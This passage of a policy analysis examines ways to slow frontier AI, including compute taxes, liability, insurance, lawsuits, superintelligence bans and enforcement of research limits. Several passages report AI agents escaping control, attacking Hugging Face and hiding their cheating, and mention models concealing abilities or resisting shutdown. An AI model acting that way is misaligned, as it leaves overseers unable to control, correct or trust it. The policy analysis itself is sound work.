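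Section 708 is less dramatic but may be more useful for a slowdown. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protects those who follow them from antitrust suits. LawAI mentions agreements to pause, or to set a pace for the growth of training runs. That protection could remove part of the legal obstacle to coordination that Amodei describes, though no company would have to join. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them (the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025), but section 708 has no expiry date.

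Export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026, generally do not apply to software that anyone can download, so they are a poor tool against open-weight models.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that would give national AI safety institutes a say over development itself. The institutes would set a compute threshold and, for any model above it, approve a schedule of tests during development. The institutes or other public bodies would run some of these tests, with access to the model's inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its country would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would need to include both the United States and China, and would ideally cover military models too. Unlike some earlier proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

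The proposal is unclear about what happens when an institute cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, which suggests that a developer needs their approval to continue. But the duty to pause begins only when they determine that the model does pose such a risk. In an uncertain case, the first rule would stop the project and the second would let it continue. Such cases could be common, given what the UK institute says about evaluations.

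Countries would also have to trust each other's institutes. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in its own country, so China would depend on an American institute's judgment of American models, and vice versa. Each institute would be asking its own government to hold back domestic companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

The first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan would have every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

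On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as the first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was also working as an evaluator.

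Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic had more control over METR's November assessment of AI-led research, because the terms let it redact any non-public information. This allowed it to withhold most of METR's key evidence.

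Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The point about authority is the most serious. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for a government that can give the bank orders.

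Embedded evaluators are therefore auditors and do not slow development by themselves. Amodei values them mainly as a way to verify other promises, and they could verify any limit on research compute or internal use. They would become part of a licensing system if a law made the next training run depend on their findings.

### Objections to licensing

Critics worry that the biggest companies would capture the licensing system. They can afford large compliance teams, know more than the regulator and would probably help write the standards, which could then shut out new competitors. Anthropic's proposed trigger would exempt most small companies, since it requires large revenue or research spending as well as compute. But it could miss some dangerous models, because better methods let smaller companies build them with less money. The trigger also wouldn't stop large companies from weakening the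 standards for themselves.

A regulator may also have too few experts. METR needed eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up research at one company. If four companies each produced a new model every four months and each review took one team eleven weeks, the regulator would need three teams to keep up. With a single team, its backlog would grow by about seven models a year. Authorised private evaluators could add capacity, as Amodei suggests, but they would compete for the companies' business and might win it by being lenient. The regulator could reduce that incentive by choosing the evaluator for each company and paying it from a common fee.

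Officials could also refuse a licence for bad reasons, for example to punish a company that had criticised the government. The June export control order, which Anthropic thought rested on minor flaws, shows how suddenly a government can act. Amodei would limit the power to block models to cases involving four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that makes the others worse) and add protections against political favouritism. Written reasons and a right to a quick court appeal would help, though judges would struggle to assess the technical evidence, and a company could lose months even if it won.

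Finally, developers could avoid licensing by moving abroad. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 H100s, and many countries could host that. The EU applies its rules to any model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. Scholefield and colleagues describe a broader scheme by Trager and others, in which countries that meet an international standard would restrict trade in AI products with those that do not. Both approaches discourage developers from selling unlicensed models, but neither would stop a developer from training one abroad and using it only for its own research.

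## Could taxes and legal liability slow AI without a ban?

Under a tax or a liability rule, a company may train any model without a licence as long as it pays, so the company decides whether the next model is worth the money. These measures slow AI only if the payments are large enough to change companies' plans, and AI companies' budgets have been growing very fast.

### A 50% tax on compute

If a government taxed compute so that an hour on an AI chip cost 50% more, the effect on use would depend on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. A tax that multiplies the price by 1 + *t* multiplies use by (1 + *t*)^(−*ε*), where *ε* is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, the 50% increase would reduce use to 1/1.5 of its former level, a drop of a third.

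If use would otherwise triple every year, it returns to its old level after

12 × *ε* × ln(1 + *t*) / ln 3

months, or about four and a half months in this example. After that, it keeps tripling every year, and companies stay four and a half months behind where they would have been. A higher tax or a higher elasticity gives a longer delay, but still only one:

| Tax on compute | Delay if elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
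|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 months | 4.4 months | 8.9 months |
| 100% | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 15 months |
| 900% | 13 months | 25 months | 50 months |

If the elasticity is 1, the government would have to triple the price including tax every year to stop growth. The tax would be 200% after one year, 800% after two and 2,600% after three.

The delay in capability would probably be shorter than the delay in compute. If better methods also make each FLOP six times as productive every year, companies would make up for the lost third in less than two months. A tax that also slowed the search for better methods would delay capability longer.

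A fixed charge per operation would stay effective longer than a percentage tax on spending, because hardware keeps getting cheaper. At constant budgets, cheaper hardware gives companies about 2.2 times as much compute every two years, so a 50% tax on spending would leave compute about as expensive after one year as it was before the tax. A fixed charge that started at 50% of the price would rise to about 74% after one year and 110% after two, without any new legislation.

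### How companies respond to higher costs

The elasticity of 1 is an assumption that describes a company with a fixed budget, which pays the tax by buying less compute. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. With a 50% tax, the same money would have covered $5.9 billion of compute and $3 billion of tax. But Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it rises by half in three and a half months. If investors supplied the extra money, the elasticity would be close to zero.

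Past growth in training runs gives little evidence of how companies would respond if only the price of training changed. The runs have grown mainly because companies expected AI to become more valuable and so spent more on them.

A large legal bill did not visibly slow Anthropic down. The company agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement was about what the company spent on compute per month in early 2026. However, it was for past conduct and, unlike a tax, didn't make the next training run more expensive.

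Companies seem to worry more about costs that their rivals avoid. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). A tax on every developer would not put one company behind its rivals, but it might change behaviour less for that reason.

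Safety requirements, like taxes, make development more expensive, but the money goes to safety work instead of the government. Suppose a rule requires a training method that leaves a model's reasoning readable but takes ten times as much compute. If chips and methods together improve 18-fold a year, developers need about nine and a half months to offset the extra compute. They also have a good reason to look for a cheaper way to comply, which is welcome if the cheaper method is just as safe but harmful if it only satisfies the wording of the rule.

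### What to tax, and how to collect it

A tax on customers' use of AI could backfire in the short run, as a release freeze could, because companies might move their spare chips to untaxed research. A tax on research compute avoids this, but companies could evade it by labelling research as customer use, as they could with compute allocation rules. A tax on all compute doesn't require separating the two, but it makes users such as hospitals pay for a danger that comes mostly from frontier research.

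The tax is fairly easy to collect from a company that rents chips, because it is invoiced for what it uses. A company that owns its data centres gets no such invoice, so someone has to meter its chips. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would run only a licensed amount of training or inference before they needed new permission. These chips would have to count the computation they run, and a tax authority could use that count to calculate the company's bill.

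Companies could still avoid a national tax by moving work abroad. A government could tax its own companies on their compute worldwide, including compute they rent through partners, but foreign developers would pay nothing unless their own governments taxed them too.

### Price or quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should set a price and when it should set an amount. The choice matters because the regulator has to guess how much companies value each unit. If it knew exactly, it could match any cap with a tax that had the same result.

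A tax on compute limits the policy's cost, because a company can pay the tax and buy any extra compute that it values more than the tax. But the tax doesn't limit how much compute companies buy or how far AI advances. A cap fixes the amount of compute, but the cost of complying could be trivial in a slump and enormous in a boom. Even a cap doesn't fix AI progress exactly, since methods keep improving.

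Suppose a government is considering either a tax of $40 a unit or a cap of 60 units. Under the tax, companies will use 80 units if AI turns out to be very profitable and 40 if it does not. If every unit does $40 of harm, the tax gives the right result in both cases, because companies use a unit only when it is worth more than the harm. The cap would block some work worth more than its harm if AI is very profitable, and would allow some worth less than its harm if it is not. Suppose instead that the first 60 units are harmless and the 61st could cause a catastrophe. The cap prevents it, whereas the tax lets companies use 20 units too many if AI is very profitable.

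Weitzman's formula covers the cases in between. If *v* is how steeply the value of an extra unit falls as companies use more, *h* is how steeply its harm rises, and *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value, then the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

*σ*²(*v* − *h*) / 2*v*².

The tax is better when *v* is larger than *h*, and the cap is better when *h* is larger. Uncertainty makes the choice matter more but does not change which option is better.

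The formula therefore supports taxes to address job losses and caps to guard against a sudden loss of control, although nobody knows where to set such a cap. A common argument for taxing carbon is weaker when applied to AI. Economists often prefer a carbon tax because one year's emissions add very little to what is already in the atmosphere, so the government can correct a badly set tax before it does much damage. But if compute use triples every year, the latest year accounts for two-thirds of all the compute ever used, and a government that set the tax too low for one year might not have a chance to correct it.

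### Negligence and strict liability

Liability makes a company pay only after harm has occurred and someone sues. Under negligence, the usual American rule, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, they have to show only that the company's activity or product caused the injury. Courts apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives.

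The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most for a company that is already careful. Suppose a project would earn $50 million but, even after every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, for an expected harm of $100 million. A company liable only for negligence would expect to pay no damages, so it would go ahead. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $50 million overall, so it would cancel the project or find a better precaution.

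Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence law works poorly for AI because a victim would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and for some of the worst risks nobody knows of one that works.

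Aguirre proposes supplementing compute caps with strict liability for developers of AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and directors could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by building something weaker, narrower or less autonomous, or by staying well below the caps. The proposal would therefore steer companies towards safer products as well as slow them down.

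Even under strict liability, plaintiffs must prove causation. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the victims have to show that the model contributed to it, perhaps years later and from records that belong to the developer.

### Harms larger than the company

Legal liability deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $500 billion could pay at most $500 billion, so its expected payment is only $5 billion. If the project promises a profit of $20 billion, the company has a financial reason to proceed, although the expected harm is five times the profit. Moving the project into a subsidiary with few assets would reduce the expected payment further, unless courts held the parent company liable. After a disaster that killed everyone,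 no court would exist to order payment.

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a disaster before one happens, through punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI agent does $100 million of damage in an incident that could easily have been far worse. The court would make the developer compensate the victims and also pay for the uninsurable risk it had taken. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement in such cases.

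In the example, the company's calculation leaves out $95 billion of expected harm. If the chance of a near miss is 20%, the punitive award would have to be $95 billion / 0.2, or $475 billion, which is nearly the whole value of the company. If the chance is 10%, the award would have to be $950 billion, which the company could not pay. The method can therefore correct the incentive fully only if near misses are much more common than disasters.

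Very large punitive awards would also conflict with current constitutional law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. For $100 million of damage, that suggests a limit of around $900 million in punitive damages. Very large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses when safety researchers and regulators most need to hear about them.

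### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would collect the money before anything goes wrong. If the company had to insure itself against the full $10 trillion, an insurer would charge at least the expected loss of $100 billion, which is the cost the company otherwise ignores. Insurers would also want to inspect the company and could charge less for safer methods, so the premium would act like a tax that varied with the danger.

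Insurers may be unable to sell such a policy. Anthropic concedes in its filing that its current insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). If the market could offer only $50 billion of cover, the fair premium for a 1% risk would be $500 million, or half a percent of the expected harm. A company worth $500 billion could pay the first $50 billion itself, so the requirement would add little to what it stood to lose. The requirement would matter more for a small developer with few assets. If the law required more cover than insurers could supply, it would work as a ban.

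Governments have already faced this problem with nuclear power. Each American reactor operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all of them would pay into a shared fund if an accident cost more than that. In return, the law caps the industry's liability at about $16 billion per accident. A similar pool for AI companies would give each of them a reason to watch the others, but a cap of that size would leave the public with nearly all of a $10 trillion loss.

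LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. It also calls for new actuarial methods to quantify AI risks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts are already considering cases under existing law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which prohibits activities that endanger the community. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments, tested them in an environment with known flaws and misled the public about its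 precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", so its case is largely about fault. A win for the state would not establish that a careful developer has to pay for any harm its models cause.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 for 80 incidents, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but $25 billion for ten million misled users. An order to change practices may do more to slow development than the penalties, because it could require safeguards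 before certain tests.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether any of the state's claims are true.

### The suit to stop more capable systems

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two court orders the groups want. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable AI.

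The groups are using liability law to ask for a quantity limit. The first order would cap capability, so the judge would need a way to measure capability. If the cap applied to each company separately, a company that was behind on 12 November would have to stay behind. The effect of the second order would depend on what counts as directing research, since people still took part in the work that Claude led at Anthropic in August. Neither order would bind a Chinese developer.

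The groups are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an amended version of Anthropic's filing, in which the company said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These warnings may help show that the companies knew of the danger, but the groups still have to persuade a judge that building a more capable model is unlawful, although no statute forbids it.

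As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Also pending was a narrower request from Florida, which in September asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without third-party approval. OpenAI had already paused training that month when Florida made the request, according to Downing's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (2026), so the pause is poor evidence that the motion slowed the company.

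Companies can also be sued for agreeing to slow down. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September antitrust suit accusing the four companies of agreeing to slow AI development. If the suit succeeded, a company that wanted to slow down would have to do so alone or get a government to order or approve an agreement with its competitors.

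## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid?

The nonprofits that sued in November want a judge to stop AI from becoming any more capable. Some politicians would instead ban superintelligence, which would let AI improve up to a point and make it a crime to go further. Such a ban would restrict how capable an AI can be, not the inputs used to build it, so it would also cover a developer who reached superintelligence with few chips and clever methods. But nobody can test a superintelligence until it has been built, and by then it may be too late to enforce the law.

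### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, according to Scher and colleagues. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

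The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions hold. Scientific consensus looks distant. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Under the second condition, superintelligence would stay illegal if most voters did not want it, even if every researcher thought it safe.

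A prohibition with conditions for lifting it can last for decades, or forever if nobody meets them. A pause with an end date ends on that date, whether or not anyone has made AI safer. The 2023 letter set a minimum length of six months but no end date. A permanent ban has no end date either, although a later legislature can repeal it.

During a short pause with an end date, companies would keep their staff and chips ready for the restart. Under a ban with conditions, they would have a reason to pay for safety research, and also to lobby whoever judges the results. A permanent ban would give investors the strongest reason to leave the field, which would reduce the overhang, but companies would also have little reason to study how to control a superintelligence.

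### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on less capable systems.

The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways, as Stan explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

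Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had used a broader definition, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might have decided that this included models already on sale. The later wording would still cover less capable systems than the October statement, which refers to essentially all cognitive tasks. The later wording also leaves open which humans to compare with, which matters because a model could beat the average adult at most tasks years before it beat the best specialist in each field.

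The second definition doesn't require general intelligence. A system that was mediocre at everything except designing and spreading lethal viruses could qualify. Officials could not safely test for this ability by letting a system try, so they would have to infer it from smaller tests.

The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The pause would also weaken as training methods improved. If setting up the department took two years and methods became six times more efficient each year, a run just under the threshold would by then match a run of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods.

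After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The proposal would therefore license advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The department, advised by an expert board, would monitor frontier models throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but this would be possible only if people could still switch the system off.

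Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This part could affect current AI much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. Those agents arguably already had one of these characteristics. Whether a model is illegal would depend on how much deception or help with weapons the department tolerated.

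People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats have since won both chambers, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and President Trump could veto it. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Several employees of AI companies support the ban, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that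 wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

### The British bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. The test in ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* is whether a system could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill does not compare AI with human intelligence.

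This definition comes closer to what people fear, and it avoids arguments over how to measure intelligence. However, it might cover a swarm of military drones that nobody would call superintelligent, and miss a system that outperformed every scientist but had no way to resist the police. An earlier proposal, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, is narrower because it covers only systems that can escape human oversight, compromise national security on their own and upset international stability.

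Sobel's bill also covers "precursor resources", defined as things measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput. A regulator could check these before a superintelligence existed. The bill would create criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban. However, bills from individual MPs rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government is still considering narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

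### What to look for before a superintelligence exists

A ban that waited for proof of superintelligence would leave developers free to get as close as they liked. To stop them earlier, a law has to use a proxy, meaning something officials can observe during development that suggests where it is heading. Each candidate would catch some harmless work and miss some dangerous work:

| Proxy | Harmless work it could catch | Dangerous work it could miss |
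|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A very large model that only forecasts the weather | A superintelligence that a better method produces with little compute |
| Measured capability | A system that excels at mathematics tests but can do little else | A model that hides its abilities, or has one that no test covers |
| Autonomy | A Mars rover that works for days without instructions | A system that only answers questions, until someone connects it to software that lets it act |
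| Intent | A start-up that promises superintelligence to impress investors | A company that wants a better coding assistant and gets much more than it planned |
| Work on self-improving systems | Software that automatically tunes the settings of a small model | A superintelligence that human researchers build by hand |

Intent is probably the weakest proxy a safety law could use. A dangerous system is just as much of a problem if a company builds it by accident, and any company could hide its intent by no longer using the word "superintelligence". Intent could still matter for punishment, because twenty years in prison would be hard to justify for a researcher who had no reason to expect the result.

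A ban on self-improvement would address the danger more directly, since many people who fear superintelligence expect AI to reach it by improving itself. But AI already helps write the code and prepare the data for its successors at every leading company, so a ban on all such work would stop most current frontier development. If the ban covered only systems that improve themselves without people, a company could evade it by having an employee approve each step without reading it.

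Combining proxies reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose three proxies each miss 20% of dangerous projects and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If meeting any one proxy makes a project illegal, the law misses under 1% of dangerous projects but catches 27% of harmless ones. If a project must meet all three to be illegal, the law catches only 0.1% of harmless projects but misses 49% of dangerous ones. Real errors would overlap, because a single new training method could defeat both a compute threshold and a set of old tests.

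Companies can also evade a ban based on a list of features by removing those features. The 1994 US assault weapons ban identified many guns by features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without them. AI developers could likewise train a model to fail a particular test for a precursor ability while keeping most of what makes it dangerous.

### How other bans define forbidden work

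Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a laboratory may keep dangerous microbes if their type and quantity make sense for a peaceful use, such as developing a vaccine. Because the convention has no list of forbidden germs, it also covers those that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. Its weakness is that the legality of a flask of microbes depends on its intended use, and the convention created no inspectorate to check that use. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

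A test of purpose would work even less well for superintelligence. The leading companies all say they want to benefit humanity, and most of them may mean it. If the danger is that people lose control of the system, building it for a good purpose, such as curing cancer, does not make it safer.

Laws on human cloning forbid a specific act instead. A law that defines its subject by an existing method can fail to cover a new one, as happened in Britain. A 1990 law regulated human embryos and defined them in terms of fertilisation. Cloning produces an embryo without fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover it. Within three weeks, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

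The 2001 Act was easy to apply because placing an embryo in a woman is a single, unmistakable step that comes months before birth. AI development has no equivalent step. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, so any line a law draws before superintelligence will be partly arbitrary.

The United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty on human cloning. Countries broadly agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but disagreed over cloning embryos for research. In 2005 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead. A superintelligence treaty could fail in the same way if countries agreed to ban superintelligence itself but not on how much of the work leading up to it to ban.

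### Restrictions on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty combines its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with restrictions on research, because better methods would otherwise make the ceiling obsolete. It would require monitoring for some research and ban research that advances frontier AI. The restrictions would also cover research that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to train one model across many scattered computers.

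*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), by one of the draft's co-authors, examines how governments could check compliance. It covers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, an established AI company, and a rogue academic or small group. The number of people to watch depends on who is included. The technical staff of the frontier companies number in the thousands, while all software engineers and chip company employees number in the tens of millions. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate.

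The paper lists 28 possible measures. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could promise asylum to whistleblowers' families. They could also offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could interview researchers and search properties with a warrant from an international judge. Undercover agents could offer researchers jobs in fake illegal projects.

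An established company would face closer monitoring. It would register its research plans in advance, keep records of meetings and experiments, and perhaps have inspectors in its offices all the time, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. An AI system could read all of the company's code and report only suspected violations to inspectors. Classifiers could also check the output of the company's models for signs that AI agents were doing the forbidden research themselves.

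Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on monitored chips. A secret team that found a better method on a small cluster would want a large cluster to make full use of the method. Inspectors who saw an unfamiliar method in the training code would know that somebody had researched it. They could also test new models for abilities that the approved methods did not explain, although finding such abilities could only justify further investigation.

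Small experiments would remain nearly undetectable. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or with about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computing in four days and would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The draft treaty would allow such clusters, since people could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

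The other half of the methods needed more compute, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team without a big cluster would have trouble telling which of its ideas were good. But a government with a hidden data centre could test them at scale, and Scher considers this the hardest problem. It gets worse if AI can do the research without human experts, because investigators then lose one of their best leads: people who might talk to a journalist or move to a suspicious address.

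The restrictions could still have a large effect even if some people evaded them, because most researchers and investors would obey the law. Scher informally guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a 10^24 FLOP training run would match today's 10^26 FLOP run after 2.6 years. If the rate of improvement fell in proportion to effort, that would take about 26 years at 10% of current effort. The delay could be shorter, since the remaining researchers might concentrate on the best ideas, and AI agents could replace many of the people who left.

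### Objections and replies

Restrictions on research would limit scientific freedom more directly than limits on chips would. Scientists would need permission to pursue some ideas and might be unable to publish others. Scher points to precedents, including the American law that makes nuclear weapons designs secret from the moment someone creates them. The government tried to enforce that law in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. American courts would probably accept a ban on running certain experiments more readily than a ban on describing them.

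The boundaries of a ban would also be vague, because safety research can improve capabilities and nobody can reliably predict such effects from a research plan. Scher suggests that researchers could register a plan and get a ruling before they start. Automated review could make this much faster than the ethics approval that medical researchers already need. Fewer people would then break the law by accident, and anyone who skipped registration would have no good excuse. However, many researchers might still avoid legal work that is close to what the ban forbids if a mistake could send them to prison.

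The surveillance would also affect mostly innocent people. Suppose inspectors use lie detectors on 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are breaking the rules. If the test catches 80% of the violators and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it will flag 16 violators and 1,998 innocent people. Scher suggests using such tests only as a reason to look further, but being investigated can itself do a lot of harm. He also warns that a government could use these powers for political repression. Whistleblower schemes carry little of that risk. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, so the surveillance might become more acceptable as AI does more of the research.

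Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice too much. In his ITIF statement on the Sanders and Casar bill (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. His reply only partly answers the objection, because the pause would cover any model above 10^25 FLOP, including one that was useful to doctors and far from superintelligent.

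Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and end the American lead, though it would let people keep using today's AI. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or expects advanced AI to save millions of lives soon, could reasonably reject the treaty. Someone who shares their fears could also doubt that the ban would work, since it would leave the research to the people most willing to ignore it.

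## How could the limits be enforced, and which are hardest to evade?

Inspectors could not watch everyone who might break a rule on AI. But they could watch what a large forbidden project needs, such as thousands of specialised chips, a building with an enormous power supply, and people who know how to use them. These are chokepoints, which so few parties control that governments can enforce a rule there. After the factories have sold their chips, seven chokepoints remain:

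| Chokepoint | Who controls it | What an inspector would see | Limits it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | Their owners; manufacturers and dealers hold the sales records | How many chips there are and where | Training ceilings, growth caps |
| Large data centres | Dozens of large operators | Racks, cooling equipment, whether the chips are running | Construction limits, training ceilings |
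| Cloud providers | A few very large companies and many small ones | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Training ceilings, licences, taxes |
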